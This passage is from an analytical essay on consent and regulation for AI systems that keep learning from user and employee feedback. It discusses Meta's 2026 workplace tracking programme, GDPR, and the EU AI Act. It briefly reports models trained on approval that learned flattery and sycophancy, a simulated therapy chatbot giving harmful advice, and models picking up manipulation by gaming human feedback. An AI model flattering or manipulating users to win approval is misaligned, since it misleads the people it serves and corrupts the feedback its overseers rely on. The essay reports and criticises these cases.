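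An autocomplete tool or a companion chatbot has no intruder to keep out, so a developer who doesn't ask for consent has to argue that asking would bias the feedback. That argument has some force. Suppose 20% of users volunteer their feedback, and 80% of the volunteers prefer short answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. Only 48% of all users prefer short answers, but the company sees 80% and trains the model accordingly. The people who declined then get a worse product. The company could correct for this without enrolling anyone unknowingly by paying a representative panel that has agreed to take part.

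### Agreeing to a system that doesn't exist yet

Users of an AI system that keeps learning after deployment can only agree to a procedure, whereas patients in a drug trial can at least learn which drug it is. The procedure covers what the reward encourages, which behaviour is off limits, who checks the model, and when the company will restore an earlier checkpoint. Agreeing to this is still meaningful if the limits are specific.

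Users' consent to the training method may not be enough. In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy experiment, the model's advice became harmful even though the rule for rewarding it never changed. A person who had agreed at the start to "training on user approval" would have understood the reward but would not have known that it would lead to harmful advice.

Hine's *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* proposes a standard drawn from American universities' rules on sexual consent. Consent must be affirmative and informed, people can withdraw it at any time, and a platform must seek it again as its AI systems change. If the effects turn out worse than anyone could reasonably have predicted, the platform must tell the people affected and remedy the harm. This standard suits systems that keep learning after deployment because it doesn't treat the first agreement as covering everything.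 However, it relies on the platform to look for bad effects and recognise them.

### Supplying feedback and living with the result

Consent to supply feedback is different from consent to receive a model that keeps changing, and people can want one without the other.

| | Receives the changing model | Receives a fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplies feedback** | An ordinary user of a live learning system | A tester whose ratings train a later release |
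| **Supplies none** | A programmer who has switched off data sharing | Someone who has declined both |

A switch labelled "help improve our product" lets users choose whether the system learns from their feedback, but not whether they use a model that is updated on other people's feedback. To offer that choice, the company also has to keep a fixed checkpoint available, which costs money and can leave users with faults that later versions have fixed. People who use the fixed checkpoint can still be exposed to the updated model indirectly, such as when colleagues share code written with it.

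One user's feedback can affect people who never consented. Requiring everyone's agreement would be the most principled solution, but it becomes impractical in large groups. If each person has an independent 99% chance of agreeing, a team of 30 would agree unanimously 74% of the time, and an organisation of 500 less than 1% of the time. In that organisation, a single refusal would deny the tool to 499 people who wanted it.

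A person who refuses to supply feedback may also benefit from a model that improved through trials on everybody else. Wilson and colleagues noticed a similar effect in software, where one variant of PRO can "free-ride" on another's exploration when the two share training data. Free-riding by people is mildly unfair, which is a reason to expect them to accept small risks, but not to impose large ones on them. CITP considers a test unethical if it puts non-participants at significant risk, even when all the participants have consented.

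### What withdrawal can undo

Deleting a person's records leaves their influence in the weights, and in a live loop even retraining without those records would not remove all of it. In simplified form, each update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · g(θₜ, Dₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights of checkpoint t, Dₜ for people's reactions to that checkpoint, g for the adjustment calculated from them, and η for the size of the step. Say that Ana's feedback is part of D₁. It changes θ₂, so in the next round her colleagues react to a model that she helped to shape. Their reactions, D₂, are different from what they would have been without her. The company can delete everything Ana contributed and still have her influence in other people's data. To remove it completely, the company would have to go back to the checkpoint from before she joined and have everyone react again.

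When users withdraw consent, the company can stop collecting their feedback, but past training stays in place. This hardly matters for a product with millions of users, because one person's influence is likely to be minute. It matters more in a firm where ten people supply all the feedback. An irreversible effect doesn't make consent invalid, since people validly agree to surgery that can't be undone. But they have to know beforehand, so a company that promises users can "withdraw at any time" should explain this limit. Someone who withdraws may also want to stop receiving the model, which is a separate choice.

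### When the system shapes the consent

Companies often treat continued use as a sign that people accept a product. For a system trained on approval, there is an argument against doing so:

1. Continued use is good evidence that people accept a product only if the product has not itself manufactured their willingness to continue.
2. Training for approval or continued use can manufacture that willingness.
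3. So continued use of such a system may be poor evidence of acceptance.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the middle step, since participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that had sided with them. A hypothetical calculation shows how continued use can become weaker evidence that users endorse it. Suppose half of a chatbot's users would endorse their use of it on reflection and half would not. At first, 90% of the endorsers and 60% of the others keep using it, so a user who stays has a 60% chance of being an endorser. After the company trains the model to retain people, 95% of the endorsers and 90% of the others stay. The chance falls to 51%, even though more users stay and so appear to consent.

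A good product also makes people want to come back. A programmer who sticks with an autocomplete tool because it saves an hour a day has a sound reason to do so. The worry applies to systems that can influence how people judge them, and it grows the longer people use them.

The request for consent can also be trained for approval, as happens when a company runs A/B tests on its consent screen and keeps whichever wording gets the most acceptances. A chatbot that has learned to please users is also a bad source of advice on whether they should share data with the company that owns it. The company can reduce the problem by asking for consent before a person first uses the system, in fixed wording approved by someone outside the product team, and by asking again after the person has taken a break from using it.

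### Ways of asking

Between silence and a signed form there are several intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it secures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People can find out that the system learns from them | Many won't read it, and the only way to refuse may be to leave |
| Opt-out | People can refuse and keep the product | It counts those who never found the setting as willing |
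| Opt-in | There is evidence of a real choice | Volunteers may be unusual, and others may still receive the result |
| Renewed consent after major changes | Agreement keeps up with the system | Someone has to notice the change, and frequent requests become a reflex |
| Consent by representatives | The group has a say over effects that its members share | A majority can overrule the people most at risk |
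| Waiver for low risk, with independent review | Outsiders check the risk without bothering everyone | Users never choose, and reviewers must judge the risk in advance |

Schaer (2017), in *Living Labs*, gives an unusually candid account of how users were notified of an experiment. Schaer's team randomly showed users of a research database different displays about their own projects, to find out what would motivate them to contribute. The team had added a paragraph about experiments to the terms of use and announced the new terms in a pop-up, and users had to accept them or stop using the site. The team did not describe the experiment in detail, partly for fear of spoiling it, and support staff noticed no real increase in queries. That does not show that users accepted the experiment, because users who were unaware of it would have had no reason to ask about it.

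Opt-in does better only if people understand what they are being asked to agree to. Hine suggests requiring people to complete short educational modules, run by a body independent of the platforms, before they can use systems that shape what they see. This would be absurd for a code-completion tool but is more reasonable for an AI companion that will learn from a lonely user, although someone eager to start chatting may click through a module as quickly as a cookie banner.

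Renewing consent needs a trigger that the company can't quietly ignore. Obvious triggers are a new reward, a new kind of data, or a new group of users, such as teenagers. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that measured changes in behaviour should also be a trigger, because a model can become harmful while its reward stays the same.

Representatives are suited to handling effects that users can't avoid individually, such as the behavior of a tool shared by a team. They can negotiate limits and demand information that no single user would get, but they shouldn't be able to override a member's objection to having intimate conversations used for training. Independent review has a similar limit. The Common Rule allows boards to waive consent partly because the risk is minimal, and that reasoning doesn't carry over to a chatbot that might change what its users believe.

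The choice among these options should depend on the risk and how easily users can see it. For autocomplete, clear notice and an easy opt-out seem sufficient. A system that gives personal advice and learns from the user's approval should require opt-in consent, offer a fixed version to those who decline, and have outside review whether or not users opt in. General chatbots are the hardest to classify because the same person may use one to fix a spreadsheet and to discuss a divorce. A company could ask for consent separately for the two kinds of conversation, or not train on the personal ones.

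### What consent does not permit

Suppose that a company does everything right and its users freely agree to a well-explained risk. It still can't harm them carelessly:

1. A person who consents to a risk accepts it for the sake of some benefit.
2. Avoidable harm is harm that the company could have prevented at reasonable cost without giving up the benefit.
3. So consent to the risk does not justify avoidable harm.

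Even if every ChatGPT user had signed a form agreeing to experimental updates, it would have been no more excusable for OpenAI to release the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. Similarly, a patient who accepts the risks of an operation has not accepted dirty instruments. Hine argues that using a social media service that might polarise people doesn't mean agreeing to be polarised, so a platform that sees it happening should step in.

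One can object that this is paternalistic. Adults are free to read horoscopes, and some may knowingly prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Respecting that preference is a reason to let them choose a flattering style, but it does not entitle the company to learn by trial and error which flattery works on people who asked for honest advice. Users also cannot accept the risk on behalf of others, such as the people whom some Claude users confronted over false stories and who had never agreed to anything.

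## Can employees freely consent to a learning system at work?

Employees may have to keep using an AI system even if they dislike how it learns, because the organisation that asks for their consent also pays their wages, assesses their work and chooses their tools. Customers with the same objection can usually stop using the system.

### What employment changes

Refusal can cost an employee something even if nobody makes a threat. Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, point out that people may join supposedly voluntary tracking schemes because they don't want to stand out. Suppose that an employee expects joining a scheme to do them harm worth h, and thinks there is a probability p that refusing would lead to a loss L. They have a reason to agree whenever

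pL > h

Suppose an employee values the harm from a learning system at $500, and losing their job would cost them $60,000. A 1% chance of losing the job for refusing is enough to make them consent, because 1% of $60,000 is $600. The employer couldn't tell their signed form from an enthusiastic colleague's. Reducing the risk of refusing would do more good than rewording the form. For example, an outside body could collect the answers so that managers never learn who refused, although in a small team they might guess.

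Employees also tend to start using a tool after others have decided how their data will be used. The employer buys the tool and often accepts the vendor's terms for everyone, including any terms about training on employees' data. By the time a programmer opens the editor, an administrator may have chosen the data-sharing setting and locked it. The vendor can then say that its customer agreed, even though that customer is the firm and the programmer may not have been asked.

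Feedback can also serve as performance data. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions shows how fast somebody works and how often they follow the tool's advice. A manager can't tell from the log whether a programmer who rejects most suggestions is careful or slow to adapt. Employees who suspect that managers read the log have a reason to give the tool positive feedback. The reward signal then reflects fear as well as the tool's value, so keeping feedback out of performance reviews protects both employees and the quality of the training data.

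Customers who help improve a chatbot get a better chatbot, but employees who help improve a tool may benefit for a while and then lose their jobs to it. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* describes this risk as the new part of workplace monitoring, because employers have watched workers closely since at least 1913, when Henry Ford's supervisors timed them with stopwatches. The tool may not replace employees, because a better tool can also increase demand for people who know how to use it. But the employer decides how to use the tool, and the employees bear most of the risk.

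### Why European regulators distrust employees' consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, accepts consent only if people give it freely. Under Recital 43, part of the law's explanatory preamble, consent should not count as a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, for example when the organisation is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the same reasoning to employment in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* (2020). The Board thinks employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing consequences, and concludes that consent should not be the legal basis for most uses of personal data at work.

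The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Its example is a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. Employees who don't want to appear in the background move to equivalent desks until the filming ends. A learning system could pass this test if employees who declined received an equally good tool that didn't learn from them. That seems feasible for autocomplete, but less so for software that assigns tasks across a whole team.

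German law leaves a little more room for employee consent. Section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act treats a benefit to the employee, or an interest that employee and employer share, as a sign that consent may be voluntary. A programmer who gets better suggestions from the tool arguably shares an interest with the firm, but an employee whose job the tool might take over does not.

An employer that can't rely on consent needs another legal basis for using employees' data. Performance of the employment contract can justify using data to pay wages, but hardly to improve a vendor's model. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the employer to have a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the employees' rights. Employees can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the employer must then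 stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Although this is in theory weaker than a right to refuse, it may protect employees more in practice, because the employer must justify using the data even if nobody dares to object.

Legitimate interests are not enough to justify using health data, which the GDPR allows only on narrower grounds. This is a serious problem for software that records screens, because employees sometimes look up medical information or write to a manager about an illness.

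If the risk to people is likely to be high, the employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting. The assessment describes what the employer will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. The employer must seek the views of employees or their representatives "where appropriate", which gives it some discretion over whether to consult them. RTÉ recommends that workers ask for a copy of the assessment and file access requests to find out what data the employer holds about them. In Ireland, the data protection regulator asks to see the relevant assessment if somebody complains. These rights help people find out what is happening, but someone who uses them alone stands out.

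Collective consultation avoids some of that exposure. In Germany, employees in most private workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule can cover a code editor that logs each person's reactions even if no manager intends to look at the logs. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore hold out for limits on who sees the logs or what the vendor may train on, without any employee having to object individually.

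Many workplaces have no works council, and the rule has gaps even where one exists. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see their data, and the court found that the rule on monitoring technology did not apply. This makes sense if the worry is a prying boss. It gives employees little help if the worry is a vendor that learns from them. (The EU's AI Act separately requires employers to inform workers about certain high-risk systems.)

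### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to record their activity. The Model Capability Initiative (MCI) captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a designated list of applications and websites, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Meta wanted to train AI agents to use software as people do, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. It told staff in a memo that they could help simply by doing their daily work.

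MCI recorded examples for training agents. It was not a live learning system, because employees were not using a model that learned from their responses. But Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said he expected agents to eventually do most of the work while employees "direct, review and help them improve". The employees' reviews would then be user feedback.

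When one employee asked whether there was a way to opt out, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." He suggested that others who worried about their personal data not check private email at work, since the software could observe Gmail. Meta did not run the programme on its European staff's computers, which Platformer attributed to privacy law and worker protections there. However, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reported that MCI could draw on more than 200 applications and websites and could capture messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff, so it could still collect some data from Europeans.

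According to heise's *After protests*, the software asked for "required consent", which some employees repeatedly ignored, while others found device settings that disabled the program. When an employer requires consent, clicking the button shows little more than that the employee has seen the notice.

Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews. Employees had to decide how much to trust this promise in the same week that Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Some started a petition, reproduced in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, which called the collection coercive and non-consensual. It said that executives had received a selective opt-out and that leadership had not produced a completed privacy review when employees asked for one. Bosworth said the project had completed a review of "the usual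 kind".

On 12 May, flyers calling MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several US offices. They cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers' right to organise, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Colleagues in Britain began a union drive. In an internal post seen by nearly 20,000 colleagues, an engineer objected to a world where people "are exploited for their training data", according to a WIRED report cited by Futurism.

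Meta made some concessions at the start of June. Employees could now pause the tracker for 30 minutes, and some could request exemptions, according to an internal memo summarised in Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). The grounds for an exemption included handling sensitive content, a poor internet connection at home and limited access to power in the field. Recording resumed automatically after each pause, so avoiding it for an eight-hour day would have taken 16 pauses, if the software allowed that many. By then, more than 1,500 employees had signed the petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

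The June memo also described tighter privacy controls. The software would summarise activities instead of recording the exact words people typed, and only a few engineers would have access to the raw data. But on 18 June Meta discovered that anyone in the company could access data from MCI. According to Ticong, the records included full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and data on people's performance. Meta applied a fix within four hours, but it did not last.

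On Monday 22 June, Meta announced that it was suspending the programme while it investigated (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). It had found no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reported that the pause surprised some staff and that Meta told the press before telling employees. Quartz (2026) cites a source who said that collection had still not stopped for everyone that afternoon. Futurism reported that Bosworth admitted the programme had fallen short of the standards set in its own privacy review.

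MCI was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), published in mid-September. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained models on it. No restart had been reported by early December.

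The signatures equal about 2% of the 78,865 people Meta employed in mid-May, before the layoffs. This doesn't show that the other 98% were willing, because the programme covered only US staff, and signing meant publicly opposing the company's leadership around the time of mass layoffs.

### Sixteen conditions for an experiment at work

Hosseini and colleagues argue that introducing a new technology at work is a social experiment whenever nobody can predict its effects. Amazon, for example, introduced warehouse robots to make jobs better and safer. Between 2016 and 2019 its warehouses with robots had serious injury rates 50% higher than those without. (The comparison doesn't prove that the robots caused the injuries, but one reported mechanism is that they brought products faster and left workers' muscles less time to rest.)

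The paper evaluates such experiments against sixteen conditions that Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, drew up for new technologies in general. The conditions spell out five principles: avoiding harm (conditions 1–7), doing good (8), responsibility (9), respect for autonomy (10–13) and justice (14–16). MCI does badly on most of them.

| Condition | How MCI did |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Doubtful: a trial with volunteers could have revealed many of the problems |
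| 2. Monitoring of data and risks that respects privacy | Failed: private records were open to the whole company |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly met: Meta added pauses after protests and suspended MCI after the exposure |
| 4. Containment of risks | Weak: the software covered over 200 applications and sites, including Gmail |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up | Unclear: it started in the AI unit but soon extended to other US staff |
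| 6. Flexible set-up without lock-in | Partly met: Meta could switch it off, though not at once for everyone |
| 7. No undermining of resilience | Unknown: it depends on whether people keep the skills that agents take over |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Arguable: better agents could help many people and could also displace workers |
| 9. Clear division of responsibilities | Unclear: executives defended the programme, but the access controls still failed |
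| 10. Subjects receive information | Partly met: staff knew about the recording, but not how Meta used the data |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Not met: Meta relied on an internal privacy review |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Only through protest |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Not met: some staff could seek exemptions, and others had 30-minute pauses |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects | Weak: the exemptions mostly concerned the type of work, not the person's situation |
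| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Doubtful: staff bore the privacy risk, and some feared for their jobs |
| 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | Doubtful: Meta could lock the data again but couldn't undo the exposure |

Meta's employees knew about the recording but couldn't refuse it, so information alone did little to protect them. When individual consent is weak, most of the protection has to come from approval by a legitimate body, influence over the trial, the option to withdraw, protection of vulnerable people, and reversibility.

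Hosseini and colleagues suggest that employees and outside bodies such as trade unions should help decide whether to adopt a technology. In their summary, they go further and call for approval by "all relevantly affected parties". Read literally, that gives every employee a veto, which is impractical in a large firm. A vote by elected representatives is more workable, and unlike with a petition, the employer has to wait for the result.

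Employees' influence over the trial matters most before it begins, when they can still shape what the reward encourages, who sees the logs and what would make the employer stop. Meta's staff had to seek changes after data collection had begun. They won the 30-minute pause after about six weeks of protest, and the suspension came only when the data proved insecure.

An employee can meaningfully withdraw from a learning system only if they can stop supplying feedback, stop using the changing version and keep the same job on the same terms. A programmer could do this by going back to a plain editor, but a warehouse worker whose tasks come from the software has no version of the job without it. Hosseini and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that the right to withdraw carries over to workplaces "very naturally and seamlessly". For workers who cannot withdraw individually, the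 realistic alternative is a collective right to suspend the system, exercised by their representatives.

An employee's vulnerability depends on their situation as well as their job. Employees on probation, agency staff, and people whose visa depends on their employer have more to lose by refusing than their colleagues do. Van de Poel's condition offers three options for them: leave them out of the experiment, give them extra protection, or make sure they particularly benefit from it. Leaving them out is simplest for a trial, provided it happens automatically, so that nobody has to apply for an exemption and explain why.

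Reversibility is partly a technical matter. A company can restore an earlier checkpoint or delete recordings it has not yet used, but it can't make a colleague forget a private conversation or easily restore a job after reorganising a department. Hosseini and colleagues therefore want employers to plan compensation before they introduce the technology. Requiring approval from representatives is probably the most useful of the five protections, because they can then insist on such a plan, along with rules for withdrawal and for stopping the trial.

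### What employees like and what helps them

Published workplace trials of systems that adapt to employees' responses are rare. One of the closest is *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Suh and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft study of software that offers short exercises for reducing stress. Eighty-six volunteers used it for four weeks. Some scheduled the exercises themselves, and others received a prompt when the software estimated that they were stressed.

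People who received the prompts completed significantly more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly further. Participants rated exercises that took little effort highest, while more demanding ones reduced stress the most. The software did not train itself on these reactions. If it had, with completed exercises or good ratings as the reward, it would have moved towards more prompts and easier exercises, which might have left employees more satisfied but no less stressed. Participants also said that the prompts helped them stick to the exercises, but they wanted some control over the timing.

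Volunteering for a four-week study is a far better basis for consent than finding a tracker on one's laptop. But the volunteers' consent covers only that study. An employer that liked the results and installed the software for everyone could not rely on it, and would also acquire a record of when each employee seemed stressed. Volunteers may also be unusually interested in reducing their stress, so the results could differ for staff who had no choice.

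### The employer's case, and who gains

Employers can make a reasonable case for training AI systems on what their staff do. The firm pays for the work, supplies the computers and generally owns what staff produce. Firms have always turned experienced employees' knowledge into manuals and training courses, and those employees don't expect royalties. An assistant that learns from everyone can spread good practice to people who would never have worked beside an expert. Meta's executives also argued that the company needed real examples of people using software, and that its own employees were the best people to learn from.

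This argument is strongest for finished work. Owning a report doesn't obviously entitle a firm to every hesitation and deleted sentence behind it or, even less obviously, to a private message that was on the screen at the time. Employees can also read and correct a manual they wrote, but they can't inspect what a model has learned from their keystrokes. Someone who accepted a job in 2015 agreed to do the work, not to supply training data for a system that might later do it instead.

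Sharing expertise through a tool does have benefits, however. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, with data on each conversation's outcome and whether the agent was a top performer, so that it would learn what the best agents did differently.

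The assistant helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. Agents with two months in the job performed as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months did without it. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often, which made the job more pleasant.

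The agents whose conduct contributed most to training the tool gained the least from it, and they could even lose pay. Suppose an expert solves 3 problems an hour and a novice solves 2. If the tool raises the novice's rate to 2.6 and leaves the expert's unchanged, the expert's lead shrinks from 50% to about 15%. If bonuses depend on how agents compare with their colleagues, the expert has helped to reduce their own pay. Agents could ignore the tool's suggestions, but that would not remove anyone's past conversations from the training data.

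Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers for such data. Companies already buy similar contributions from outsiders. RTÉ reports that Scale AI, a data company 49% owned by Meta, pays clinicians up to $120 an hour to write diagnostic questions and rank a model's answers. Other companies reportedly pay lawyers up to $130 an hour and senior executives more than $500. These people do extra work at an agreed price, and they can turn it down. An employer may get comparable material from employees' ordinary work at no extra cost.

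These rates overstate the value of an hour of ordinary work as data, since much of that work is routine that the model has already learned. One person's contribution is also hard to value once training has combined it with everyone else's. But a firm doesn't need an exact figure to share the gains. It could pay a team-wide bonus when the tool saves money, keep experts' bonuses from falling because of their own contributions, or guarantee for some period that nobody will lose a job to a system they helped train.

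How a firm pays for feedback also affects both the feedback and employees' consent. Paying for each thumbs-up would encourage staff to give one whatever they thought of the tool, so payment shouldn't depend on what people say about it. If only those who join are paid, those who refuse miss out on money, which is a particular problem for the lowest-paid staff. A bonus for the whole team, including those who declined to give feedback, avoids this. Some people would then be paid without contributing data, but an employer that wants to know who is really willing may accept that expense.

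## What do the law and the terms of service give people who supply feedback?

A firm that shares the gains from its employees' feedback usually does so by choice. People's rights depend on where they live, what the system is for, and which settings they or their employer have chosen. The EU has one law on AI systems and another on personal data. The United States has no general federal law on either, so Americans depend more on state law and companies' own terms of service.

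### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices for all AI systems, but most of its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, managing workers, grading students and assessing credit.

A code editor or a general chatbot is not normally high-risk under the EU AI Act. But CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new "provider", the party with most of the legal duties. An employer that used a code editor's log of accepted suggestions to score workers' performance could therefore take on duties that the vendor never had.

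Many of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | What it requires | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability | All | 2 February 2025 |
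| Article 15 | Control of feedback loops | High-risk systems that keep learning | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26 | Notice to workers | High-risk systems at work | Same as Article 15 |
| Article 43 | New assessment after a substantial modification | High-risk | 2 August 2026, though the main duties it checks start later |
| Articles 60 and 61 | Informed consent to real-world tests | High-risk systems not yet released | 2 August 2026 |

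Of these provisions, only Article 5 helps a user of an ordinary chatbot. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

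Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply to a company whose model learned to manipulate people by accident, because it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that have that objective. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also accept that a model can pick up manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, without its provider intending it.

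If a company released the simulated therapy chatbot that encouraged a few users to take drugs, the ban would probably apply. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the flattering GPT-4o update. Flattery that leaves millions of people slightly overconfident may not significantly harm any one of them, and someone would have to find the users it did harm. A mental illness can count as a disability under the list of vulnerabilities, but the list leaves out people who are gullible or lonely, whom a model could also learn to target.

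A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can act on a complaint, inspect a company's premises, and order it to explain its system and keep relevant data. A user can therefore complain without proving how the model was trained, but the AI Office doesn't have to investigate.

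### Feedback loops and continued learning

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the provision, contains the rule closest to live learning. It requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, software might assign the best sales leads to the staff it rates highest. Those staff then sell more, and in the next round of training their sales count as evidence that the ratings were right.

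It is less clear whether this rule covers flattery. An answer that leans towards the user's opinion is biased in the ordinary sense, and the user's approval of it is then used in training. A provider could argue that the rule covers only errors and discrimination. I think the wording fits the broader reading, which includes flattery, better, but authorities can't enforce the rule until December 2027 at the earliest, so the question may stay open for some time.

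A new article added by the Omnibus also allows providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as people's ethnicity or health to find and correct certain biases. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs, but it does not oblige providers to look for bias.

Continued learning also raises the question of when a system has changed enough to need another check. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before releasing it. *Article 43* requires another assessment after a "substantial modification". If every new checkpoint counted as one, a high-risk system updated as often as Composer would need an assessment every five hours.

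The Act avoids this by exempting changes that the provider determined in advance and had assessed at the start. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes these changes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

How well this protects people depends on how precisely the provider has to describe the changes. A provider might commit to keeping a hiring tool's error rate below 5% for every age group, which an assessor could test. Or it might write that the tool will "adapt to recruiters' preferences", which would cover almost anything the tool could learn, including recruiters' prejudices. On a strict reading, a harmful habit that nobody foresaw can't have been determined in advance, so it would require a new assessment, but the provider would have to notice the habit first.

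Systems released before the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. Suppose that in November 2027 a company releases a staff evaluation tool that keeps learning from managers' reactions. If learning alone doesn't count as a change of design, the tool could behave quite differently by 2030 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

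### Consent before release, notice afterwards

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act come closest to the consent rules of research ethics. A provider that wants to test a high-risk system on people in real-world conditions needs their freely given, informed consent. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61* summarises what participants must be told, including the test's aims and duration, and their right to refuse or leave at any time without giving reasons or being disadvantaged. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* includes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test.

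These rules cover only tests before the system is released. A company that tests a hiring tool on 200 applicants in the month before launch needs their consent. If it then launches the tool and lets it learn from 200,000 applicants, those two articles no longer apply, although far more people are exposed and the tool keeps changing. The consent rules have formally applied since August 2026 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). But the rules that define which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027 or later, so it is uncertain how much force the consent rules have before then.

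After a high-risk AI system is released, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an employer to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it at work. The employer doesn't have to offer workers a way to refuse, and the article doesn't specifically require it to say that the system learns from them. Workers with a works council may be able to negotiate for both a way to refuse and this disclosure.

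### Legitimate interests and the right to object

The GDPR applies whenever a company trains on personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk, and the Omnibus leaves it unchanged. Companies that train on European users' data usually rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, so they face the same balancing test as an employer.

In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that developing an AI model, for example to build a chatbot that assists users, can pass this test. Whether it does depends on the case, including whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. Implicit feedback, such as a programmer deleting a line of code, is harder to justify on this basis because the programmer may not expect the company to learn from it, while somebody who presses a thumbs-up button probably does.

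Users have the same right to object as employees do, and a company can override it only for compelling reasons. Some companies go further than the law requires. When Meta began training on European adults' public posts and their chats with its AI assistant in 2025, it provided an objection form and promised to honour every objection. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction to stop the training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it in May 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed, in a separate bill, to make the right to object to AI training unconditional.

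A company relying on legitimate interests can use the data of people who do nothing, which it couldn't do if it needed their consent. This is the main difference between objection and consent, and it gives the company little commercial reason to make the objection form easy to find.

### The United States

No general US law requires a company to get consent before it experiments on its customers. The Common Rule doesn't cover most privately funded product tests, and privacy law mainly requires companies to be honest about what they do with data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach notice and consent. The company publishes a policy, and the customer has to find it, understand it and decide whether to use the service.

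The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about their data. In three cases it made companies delete personal information and the algorithms they had trained on it. This remedy is unusually strong because it removes the influence of the data as well as the records. But King and colleagues knew of no such privacy action against a large developer of language models.

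Some states give their residents further rights. Californians can ask a company what information it has collected about them, have that information corrected or deleted, and limit the use of sensitive information such as health data. California does not prohibit companies from collecting the information. When King and colleagues wrote, 19 other states had passed consumer privacy laws since California's took effect in 2020, but none was as broad.

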